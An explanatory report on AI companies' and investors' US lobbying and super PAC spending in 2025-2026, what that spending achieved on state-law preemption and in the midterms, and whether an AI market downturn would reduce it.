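# AI industry lobbying and political spending in 2025, and whether a downturn would weaken it

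## Who spent money on AI politics in 2025, and how much?

AI companies and their investors became large political spenders in the United States during 2025. Much of the spending concerned who would write the rules for AI. Congress had passed no general AI law and several states were passing their own, but much of the industry preferred a single set of national rules that would override state law (known as preemption). A proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years (the "moratorium") failed in the Senate that summer. In August, a group of Silicon Valley donors announced a $100 million fund to elect politicians friendlier to the industry. By then, several of the leading companies were already on course for a record year of lobbying in Washington.

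AI companies did not all back the same side. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has promised $40 million to a group that wants stricter rules. The steep fall in AI shares in November 2026 raised the question of whether the industry's political spending would continue in a downturn, and whether the industry would lose influence if it stopped. Both answers depend partly on who is paying and where their money comes from.

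### How the money moves, and what the public can see

Lobbying means paying people to make a case to lawmakers and officials, often by briefing them or drafting legislative text. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists must report every quarter. A lobbying firm reports the income it received from each client, and a company with lobbyists on its own staff reports what it spent. Both list the issues they worked on, but not how much of the money went to each, so a company that lobbied on AI, taxes and children's online safety in one quarter reports a single total.

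Lobbying firms sell some services that don't require a disclosure filing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that TurbineOne, a defence AI company, takes advice on messaging from the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners. Forbes Tate has not registered as TurbineOne's lobbyist, so its fee is not public.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, but may not give them money or coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of this spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Super PACs that work on federal elections must report their donors' names and the date and amount of each donation to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so those details are available for the donations described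 below.

A 501(c)(4) group is a non-profit that may campaign on issues and, within limits, in elections. It does not have to name its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the non-profit, not the people who funded it. Critics call this "dark money".

### Leading the Future

The $100 million fund was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025 with support from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to back friendly Democrats and Republicans in state and national politics and oppose politicians it saw as holding AI back, starting in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In its press release, the network promised to fight policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or slow the spread of AI's benefits. Other early supporters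 included the AI company Perplexity, the investor Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

Two strategists ran Leading the Future, one from Democratic politics and one from Republican politics. Josh Vlasto had worked for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and for Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods Leading the Future set out to copy. Zac Moffatt had been digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and headed Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm.

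The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and to American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. In October 2026 a further committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements for candidates who favour data centres. The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that runs issue campaigns and "grassroots" organising against stricter regulation. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile in the writer Molly White's tracking project, lists the group's income as undisclosed, so the donor figures that follow are a minimum for the whole network.

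Leading the Future had raised about half of the $100 million by the end of 2025. It had taken in $50.8 million and still held $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), which drew on the network's FEC filings. It therefore spent only a little over $1 million in 2025, and the rest served as a threat of future spending.

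Nearly all of that first $50.8 million came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture firm, gave $12.5 million each on August 22, 2025, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each on September 12. Conway added $500,000 in October. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026, bringing their combined total to $50 million.

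Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, but the second half, due in early 2026, never came. Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that there were no plans to give more and that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" for people at the company, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said in a post that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The Brockmans' $50 million and another $50 million from the venture capitalists would have made up the $100 million promised at the launch. Contributions so far are about $19 million short of that. The shortfall is less than the missing $25 million because other donors also gave.

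Citation Needed's latest totals put the network's receipts at $80.8 million, with $75.1 million going to the lead committee, $5.5 million to Think Big and $250,000 to American Mission. The two founders and the Brockmans account for $75 million, about 93% of the total. The network reported spending $37.6 million for or against candidates in 50 races. Half of that supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and 22% opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores of New York.

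*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network had just over $20 million left after the November 2026 election. If these counts cover the same period, about $20 million or more went on something other than reported support for or opposition to candidates. Running costs and transfers to allied groups are likely explanations, but the money is hard to trace. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules.

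News reports often say that "Andreessen Horowitz" gave the $50 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* records all four gifts as coming from individuals, not the firm, though the distinction may matter little because those individuals founded the firm and share its name. AI is only part of the firm's political spending. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* cites a New York Times count that put the firm's giving to political committees at more than $115.5 million for the election cycle, over twice the $50 million that went to Leading the Future.

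### Meta's super PACs and the Public First network

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up its own super PACs to influence state politics, where most AI laws were coming from. It has allocated $65 million to electing AI-friendly state officials in 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is more than Andreessen and Horowitz together gave Leading the Future, and it comes from the company's budget rather than its founders' personal money. Totals for spending on House and Senate races don't include it.

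Two former members of Congress founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, and like that group it has one arm for each party. It backs candidates who favour stronger government control over AI, including compulsory testing and audits. Its central non-profit, Public First Action, lobbies officials and supports two political committees. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026).

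Public First Action may not use Anthropic's $20 million July gift to influence an election for any federal, state or local office, according to an Anthropic spokesperson's statement in CFi.CN's *Anthropic再捐2000万支持AI监管政策* (2026). But if the group uses the gift to pay for its lobbying and issue campaigns, it can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Some of the election money has come from Anthropic staff giving personally. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Amodei and five employees together gave more than $2.2 million, according to a Bloomberg count cited in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). These donations cannot be all of the money, because Stan puts Public First's spending in support of Bores alone at about $15 million, nearly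 twice what Leading the Future spent against him. In July 2026, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

The division exists within companies as well as between them. Stan reported that some OpenAI staff announced in July 2026 that they were putting together over $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes the one their president had funded.

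Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-linked super PACs and dark money groups in both camps ahead of the 2026 midterms. AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, according to Molly White's tracker. The $180 million figure measures donations, including those to non-profits, rather than spending on races.

### Lobbying in Washington

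Lobbying is the older and steadier channel. Meta, which has lobbied Washington since 2009, is by far the biggest spender. The specialist AI companies started more recently and spend much less, but their lobbying budgets have grown very fast.

The table gives federal lobbying in millions of dollars. The 2025 totals for Meta, Nvidia (the dominant maker of AI chips) and OpenAI come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. Anthropic's comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). The 2024 figures for Meta and Anthropic are calculated from the percentage increases in those sources. The first-quarter 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), except Nvidia's, which comes from Tech Oversight. The second-quarter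 figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24.3 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | about 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 1.8 | 1.49 (to August) | – | – |

The Andreessen Horowitz row is less complete than the others. American Bazaar, citing TechCrunch, reports that the firm spent $1.8 million in 2024 and $1.49 million in 2025 up to August, already more than the venture capital industry's trade association had spent. Bloomberg Government found that the firm paid outside lobbyists $1 million for AI work in 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024.

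Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* reported that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic all spent less on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before, with Nvidia's spending down by about half a million dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic then set records in each of the next two quarters. By June 2026, Anthropic had spent more that year than in all of 2025.

Some of this lobbying concerned issues other than AI safety laws. Nvidia wanted permission to sell its advanced chips in China. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and its first-quarter filing lists defence procurement and "acceptable use policy" among its subjects. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic, which forced it to take models offline and negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI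 policy fights* (2026). Given these disputes, Anthropic would be hiring lobbyists whatever its views on regulation.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. For the same quarter, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% on the second quarter. That would make the second-quarter total about $6.1 million, but the companies' figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. The Project On Government Oversight may have counted outside lobbying firms' fees twice, by adding those firms' reports to the companies' own, which normally include the fees already. If the 23% is right, a third-quarter total comparable with the table would be closer to $5.4 million.

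### Why the published totals disagree

Two figures for 2025 come up often: $71 million and nearly $130 million. They measure different things, and neither is the amount the AI industry spent lobbying on AI.

The $71 million figure comes from Issue One. It covers all federal lobbying by eight companies (Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X), whether or not it concerned AI. It includes $8.3 million from ByteDance, which was fighting over the forced sale of TikTok that year. It omits Amazon, which spent $17.89 million, and Anthropic.

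Bloomberg Government estimates that lobbying firms earned nearly $130 million from AI-related work. Its reporters searched disclosure reports for several dozen keywords, from "large language model" to "self-driving" and "internet of things", and added up the fees on every report that matched. This overcounts some fees, because a report that mentions AI among five other issues counts in full, but it also leaves out the reports that companies file for their own in-house lobbyists. The total includes spending by the industry's opponents. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025.

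Totals can vary even for a single company. Issue One puts Alphabet's 2025 total at $16.62 million, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, puts it at $13.10 million. The totals probably differ because the two counts include different subsidiaries.

These federal figures leave out lobbying in state capitals, where most of the AI laws that the industry objects to were written, as well as advertising, public relations and unregistered advice like the kind TurbineOne buys. They also exclude gifts to the president's causes. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* suggests that such gifts may be more effective than traditional lobbying while the White House dictates most AI policy. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the new White House ballroom. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. They gave the same amount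 to Leading the Future, and each sum is more than eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

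## What did the money achieve?

The industry's super PACs wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws and wanted voters to reject lawmakers who push for tougher rules, as Stan reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Congress had not passed a preemption law by December 2026. The industry had won more from the White House than from Congress, but its results in the 2026 elections were weak.

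### The moratorium

On May 11, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Section 43201 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. It would also have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, according to the bill text in the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority as long as its provisions mainly concern taxes and spending. Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* described the ban as unlikely to pass that test.

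The same article notes that a month earlier, tech executives had urged Congress to stop states from making their own rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Google also wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). But Anthropic has broadly opposed preempting state rules, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

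The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported two late changes to the moratorium, which now covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems in interstate commerce and exempted laws that impose criminal penalties.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, replaced the flat ban with a condition on federal money. Under the text his committee released on June 5, a state that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding could not enforce its AI laws, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The link to spending helped the provision meet the Senate's rules for reconciliation bills. Built In's *What Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Means for AI Regulation* reports that the Senate parliamentarian,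 who decides what such a bill may contain, let it stand.

The condition also gave senators a new reason to object. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that later wording put all $42 billion of BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband in poorly served areas, at risk. Reuters described the condition as applying only to the new $500 million. According to Axios (2025), some Republicans shared the worry about internet grants, and others thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping.

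Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. MeriTalk reported that more than 260 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress.

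Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It cut the pause to five years and exempted child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of artists' voices. Critics said that even exempted laws could be blocked if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. At 4:24 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Cruz in favor and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against (Senate Press Gallery, 2025).

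The moratorium had more support than the margin suggests. Cruz said that the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the measure, said that hours earlier "it looked like the moratorium might have survived". Once Blackburn had withdrawn from the compromise, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting for a measure that was going to fail.

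The industry's lobbying got a very broad ban through the House and close to passing the Senate. The ban failed because Republican governors and state legislators wanted to keep their own powers, and Republican senators listened to them. The industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, did not launch until August, so the vote can only be used to judge its lobbying.

### The defence bill and the executive order

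House Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, when they considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is fighting state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from the BEAD broadband money that does not pay for building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these provisions and the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group.

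An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue a state or withhold some grants, but it cannot repeal a state law, which stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, said four days after the signing that the U.S. president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Issue One counts the order among the tech companies' biggest wins, but overstates its effect by claiming that it "imposed a moratorium on AI regulation".

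In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

Pressure can weaken a law before any court rules on it, as it did in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. The legislature then replaced the act with a weaker one based on giving notice to consumers, and Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, though, because Colorado had already postponed the original act in 2025, before the executive order.

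Pressure did not work everywhere. The White House pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against AI super PAC money instead, and won his state Senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. Reason counted nearly 100 such laws when the moratorium failed. California's law on safety disclosures by the largest AI developers has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which sets similar duties, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

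Proposals in Congress have become narrower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchasing.

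On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which a federal law would set a minimum and stronger state laws would survive. The industry would get a national standard, but the state-by-state differences it complains about would remain. This version has better prospects than the one the industry wanted because Democrats take control of the House in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to outlast the midterms, though a federal standard is possible.

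Anthropic, an opponent of federal preemption, has wavered. According to Curi, it proposed an AI safety bill in October 2026 that included preemption, then retreated from parts of the bill.

### The race against Alex Bores

The super PACs' biggest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future wanted to defeat lawmakers like Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Its rival Public First supported Bores, who finished second to Micah Lasher.

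Estimates of the spending vary:

- Stan reports more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him, or roughly $23 million together.
- Sledge, using federal records available in late October, puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million.
- White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, gives a combined total for the three most expensive races. After subtracting her figures for the other two, about $27 million is left for this district. Her count covers all crypto and AI super PACs, which may explain why it is higher.

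Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted but not a friendlier member of Congress, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. It is hard to credit either network with the result. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future and still lost. One critic told Axios that Leading the Future had not said "a word celebrating Bores's loss", and took this as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible.

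### The retreat to safe seats

Both networks spent most of their money in the primaries, $50.7 million by Sledge's count. Leading the Future still had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but it spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Five days before the vote, Sledge found that contested general election races had received only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

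The main exception was South Carolina. Trump had chosen Darline Graham to fill the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and she received more money from pro-AI groups than any other candidate in the country. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race. Stan puts the AI spending for Graham at $4.8 million, Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, at $4.5 million based on third-quarter filings, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, at nearly $4.1 million.

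Graham had problems besides AI. She ran about 10 points behind her party's candidate for governor (Gioino, 2026, *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night, South Carolina rejects the*). That gap suggests a weakness of her own, beyond the national swing against Republicans. The data centre attacks may have contributed to it, but so may her appointment by Trump.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races for 68 seats, according to White's election guide. That total includes both sides of the fight over AI regulation, so it doesn't measure what the industry spent to weaken regulation. About $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. More than a quarter of the total went to the Bores race.

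The day after the election, White found that crypto and AI super PACs had put $74.7 million into the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million into the winning side. But most of the losing money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio.

Public First's Republicans also did poorly. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI camp lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Democrats won both chambers, and a few million dollars was unlikely to protect a candidate from a swing of that size.

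### Why win rates show little

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model, shows how a network can lose its big races and still report success. Fairshake's side won 86 of the 93 races it entered (92%). In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

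Those 74 favourites would probably have won without Fairshake. A super PAC could report the same 74 victories without changing any votes if it picked its candidates from the forecasts. White's election guide found the same pattern across crypto and AI super PACs combined. Safe bets made up 61% of their races but received only 18% of their money.

In a seat that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, so spending there may still win the gratitude of someone who will serve for years. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won the nomination for an open seat. The advertisement praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). If the advertisement worked, the network may have gained an ally, but his win is not evidence that voters in the district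 want lighter AI rules.

### Public opinion

The industry's election spending met strong public hostility. Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own community, according to a May 2026 Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In a September CNN poll, more than 75% of respondents were fearful or concerned about the growth of AI. Curi cites another poll in which a majority said AI was bad for society. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

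These views gave Democrats a useful line of attack. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, compared with the AI super PACs' $79 million. The advertisements linked data centres to electricity bills, water shortages and tax breaks. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut told Axios in October that Democrats should also "make the AI industry's political money an issue". Accepting that money is now a risk for candidates in close races.

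It is less clear how many seats the issue decided. Newsweek, which had rated every member of Congress on AI, found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". But Republicans generally favoured data centres much more than Democrats did, so in a bad year for Republicans most of the losers would have been boosters anyway. Newsweek does not compare the losers with Republicans in similar districts who kept their seats, which would be the useful comparison.

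Hostility to data centres also differs from support for AI safety laws. A voter angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on whether Congress should override the RAISE Act. The hostility limits the industry's power mainly by making it politically risky for legislators to side with the industry on any issue.

### How much credit does the money deserve?

The strongest evidence that the spending worked is the executive order. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's gifts to Trump's inauguration and causes, which began in late 2024, produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. The timing is consistent with that claim, but the administration had other reasons to favour the industry. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, was a technology investor, and Issue One reports that he and his firm still held more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. Officials with those interests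 might have written a similar order without any donations. Leading the Future's election spending contributed little, since the network had spent only about $1 million by the end of 2025.

Nvidia has a better claim to have got what it lobbied for. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Issue One says the company has landed "several major policy wins" since late 2022, on a lobbying budget of about $6 million over three years. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had direct access to the president, which may have mattered more. The H200 decision was a win for Nvidia rather than for the whole industry, since Anthropic had argued for tighter limits on chip sales.

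Tech companies partly succeeded in New York, where they lobbied against the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill into law that December, once legislators had agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The absence of a binding federal AI law suits companies that want light regulation, but it is weak evidence that lobbying works. Congress has also failed for years to pass a general online privacy law, as Blackburn complained on the Senate floor during the moratorium debate. Blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one, and the industry has repeatedly failed to get Congress to pass a preemption bill.

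Altman said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. As OpenAI's chief executive, he was well placed to judge, but he also had reason to distance the company from the super PAC its president had funded.

Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure. A super PAC with tens of millions of dollars can influence a lawmaker without spending any of it, if the lawmaker drops a bill or softens an amendment to avoid becoming a target. No filing records that decision, and few politicians would admit to it. Counting the bills lawmakers introduced doesn't measure deterrence either, because nobody knows how many they would have introduced without the threat.

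This kind of fear depends on a reputation for winning. Fairshake claimed credit after Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, and White argues that much of its power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of the same treatment. In November 2026, Brown won the state's other Senate seat despite the $64 million spent to stop him. Leading the Future has no comparable victory, but lawmakers who write AI bills in 2027 will know that it has more than $20 million left.

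## Would a downturn reduce the spending?

Some critics of the AI industry have been hoping for a crash. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argued in 2024 that AI executives would become distracted and lose political influence when funding dried up. He thought artists, environmentalists, exploited workers and people worried about AI safety would then have a short time in which they could together win restrictions such as product liability rules and limits on computing power. Ellen's *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) argued again the following April that executives short of money would "struggle to counter coordinated efforts to restrict their reckless actions".

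This argument depends on two assumptions: that a crash would cut the industry's political spending, and that the cuts would reduce its influence. The first is easier to test because lobbying budgets are public and the cryptocurrency industry went through its own crash in 2022.

### What counts as a crash

Ellen's forecasts have changed several times. In 2024 he expected a crash within a few years, and at one point put the chance at 80% or more. He also wrote that a crash had become less likely because the incoming Trump administration had close ties to tech investors. In April 2025 he thought the bubble was "most likely to pop by 2027".

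That month Ellen offered to bet on a crash in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, at odds that implied only a 12.5% chance of one. When a reader asked why he wanted such favourable odds if he thought a crash likely, he replied that he wanted to profit.

Marcus Abramovitch took up the offer, and Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) published the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Ellen would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and receive $25,000 if there was, which implied a chance of about 17%. A crash meant that at least two of three things had happened:

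- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue was below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

The two AI companies passed their thresholds easily. By February 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had reached $14 billion. Abramovitch has asked for payment.

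None of the bet's three tests depended on share prices, so Nvidia's shares could lose almost half their value, as they did in the autumn of 2026, without affecting the result. Whether sales or share prices fall also matters for political spending, because a fall in sales squeezes company budgets, while a fall in share prices mainly hurts donors whose wealth is in shares.

Several readers of Ellen's April post doubted that a crash would do the companies much harm. Mitchell_Porter pointed out that Google had plenty of cash and that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic. Knight Lee expected stronger companies to buy the failing ones, and put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%. Vladimir Nesov argued that AI companies could cut their spending on training at short notice, and that a glut of data centres would make computing cheaper for them. On another forum, a reader of Ellen's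 post thought the government might prop the companies up.

Ellen replied that the failure of one leading company would spread to others, but he conceded that a crash "is by itself not enough to deter these companies". The point about takeovers also applies to lobbying. If Microsoft bought OpenAI, OpenAI's lobbying would move into the budget of a profitable company that has lobbied Washington for decades.

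### What the companies can afford

Lobbying costs AI companies very little compared with their revenue. OpenAI spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, roughly 0.02% of its revenue of about $13 billion. Anthropic spent $3.1 million, roughly 0.08% of its revenue of about $4 billion.

Both companies lose money, and their lobbying spending is about as small relative to their losses as it is to their revenue. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. Closing its Washington lobbying operation would have reduced that loss by less than 0.01%. Ellen estimates that computing accounts for more than half of the AI companies' costs, so a finance chief who needed to save billions would have to start there.

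Election money is a larger expense than lobbying. The $40 million Anthropic has promised to Public First Action is about thirteen times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025 and about 1% of its revenue that year. Election money would also be easier to cut, because a company can skip a donation without laying anyone off.

Meta could afford to keep spending through almost any downturn. Its 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, mostly from advertising. Its federal lobbying that year and the $65 million it set aside for state elections together equal less than 0.05% of that revenue. A recession would reduce advertising revenue, but not by enough to make this spending hard to afford.

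The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz, who supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's money, are more exposed to a downturn. Much of Greg Brockman's wealth is presumably in OpenAI shares, which are not publicly traded. Andreessen and Horowitz own stakes in start-ups whose value would fall with the sector, although venture firms also collect yearly fees on money their investors have already committed. All four could probably still afford to give, but they may be less willing to give $12.5 million at a time if their wealth has halved on paper.

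The biggest cut in AI political money so far came when Brockman ruled out his second donation. That had nothing to do with the market, since AI shares didn't peak until four months later.

A downturn could also hurt advocates of stricter AI regulation. Public First depends heavily on Anthropic and on donations from Anthropic's staff, whose wealth is tied to the company's share price. If Anthropic cut its giving and Meta did not, total spending would fall, but advocates of light regulation would gain influence relative to their opponents.

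### Research on companies in trouble

A company may stop lobbying even if it can afford to continue, since firms in trouble often cut small budgets as well as large ones. But two studies suggest that companies tend to keep lobbying.

In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2014), William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra followed publicly traded US companies from 1998 to 2006. Only about a tenth of them lobbied in any given year, but a company that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying in the next. The economists attribute this persistence to the cost of starting: a company has to hire people, learn the rules and get to know officials, and it may have to pay those costs again if it stops and comes back.

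They also examined what companies did when the annual limit on H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, dropped from 195,000 to 65,000. Companies that already lobbied shifted their efforts to immigration, but few others started lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic have now paid most of those starting costs. But the 92% figure only measures whether a company lobbied at all, so a firm that cut its lobbying budget by three quarters would still count as persistent.

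In *Corporate Distress and Lobbying* (2014), Manuel Adelino and Serdar Dinç studied how companies' financial health related to their lobbying around the $787 billion stimulus act that Congress passed in February 2009. They measured each company's health by the price of insuring its debt against default. Companies in weaker financial health lobbied more, and companies that spent more on lobbying were more likely to receive stimulus money.

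The stimulus gave struggling companies an unusually good reason to lobby, because Congress was handing out the money they needed. An AI company might do the same if it wanted government contracts or support, but the study is weaker evidence that it would keep paying to fight state safety laws. Neither study covers donations to super PACs.

### Crypto after 2022

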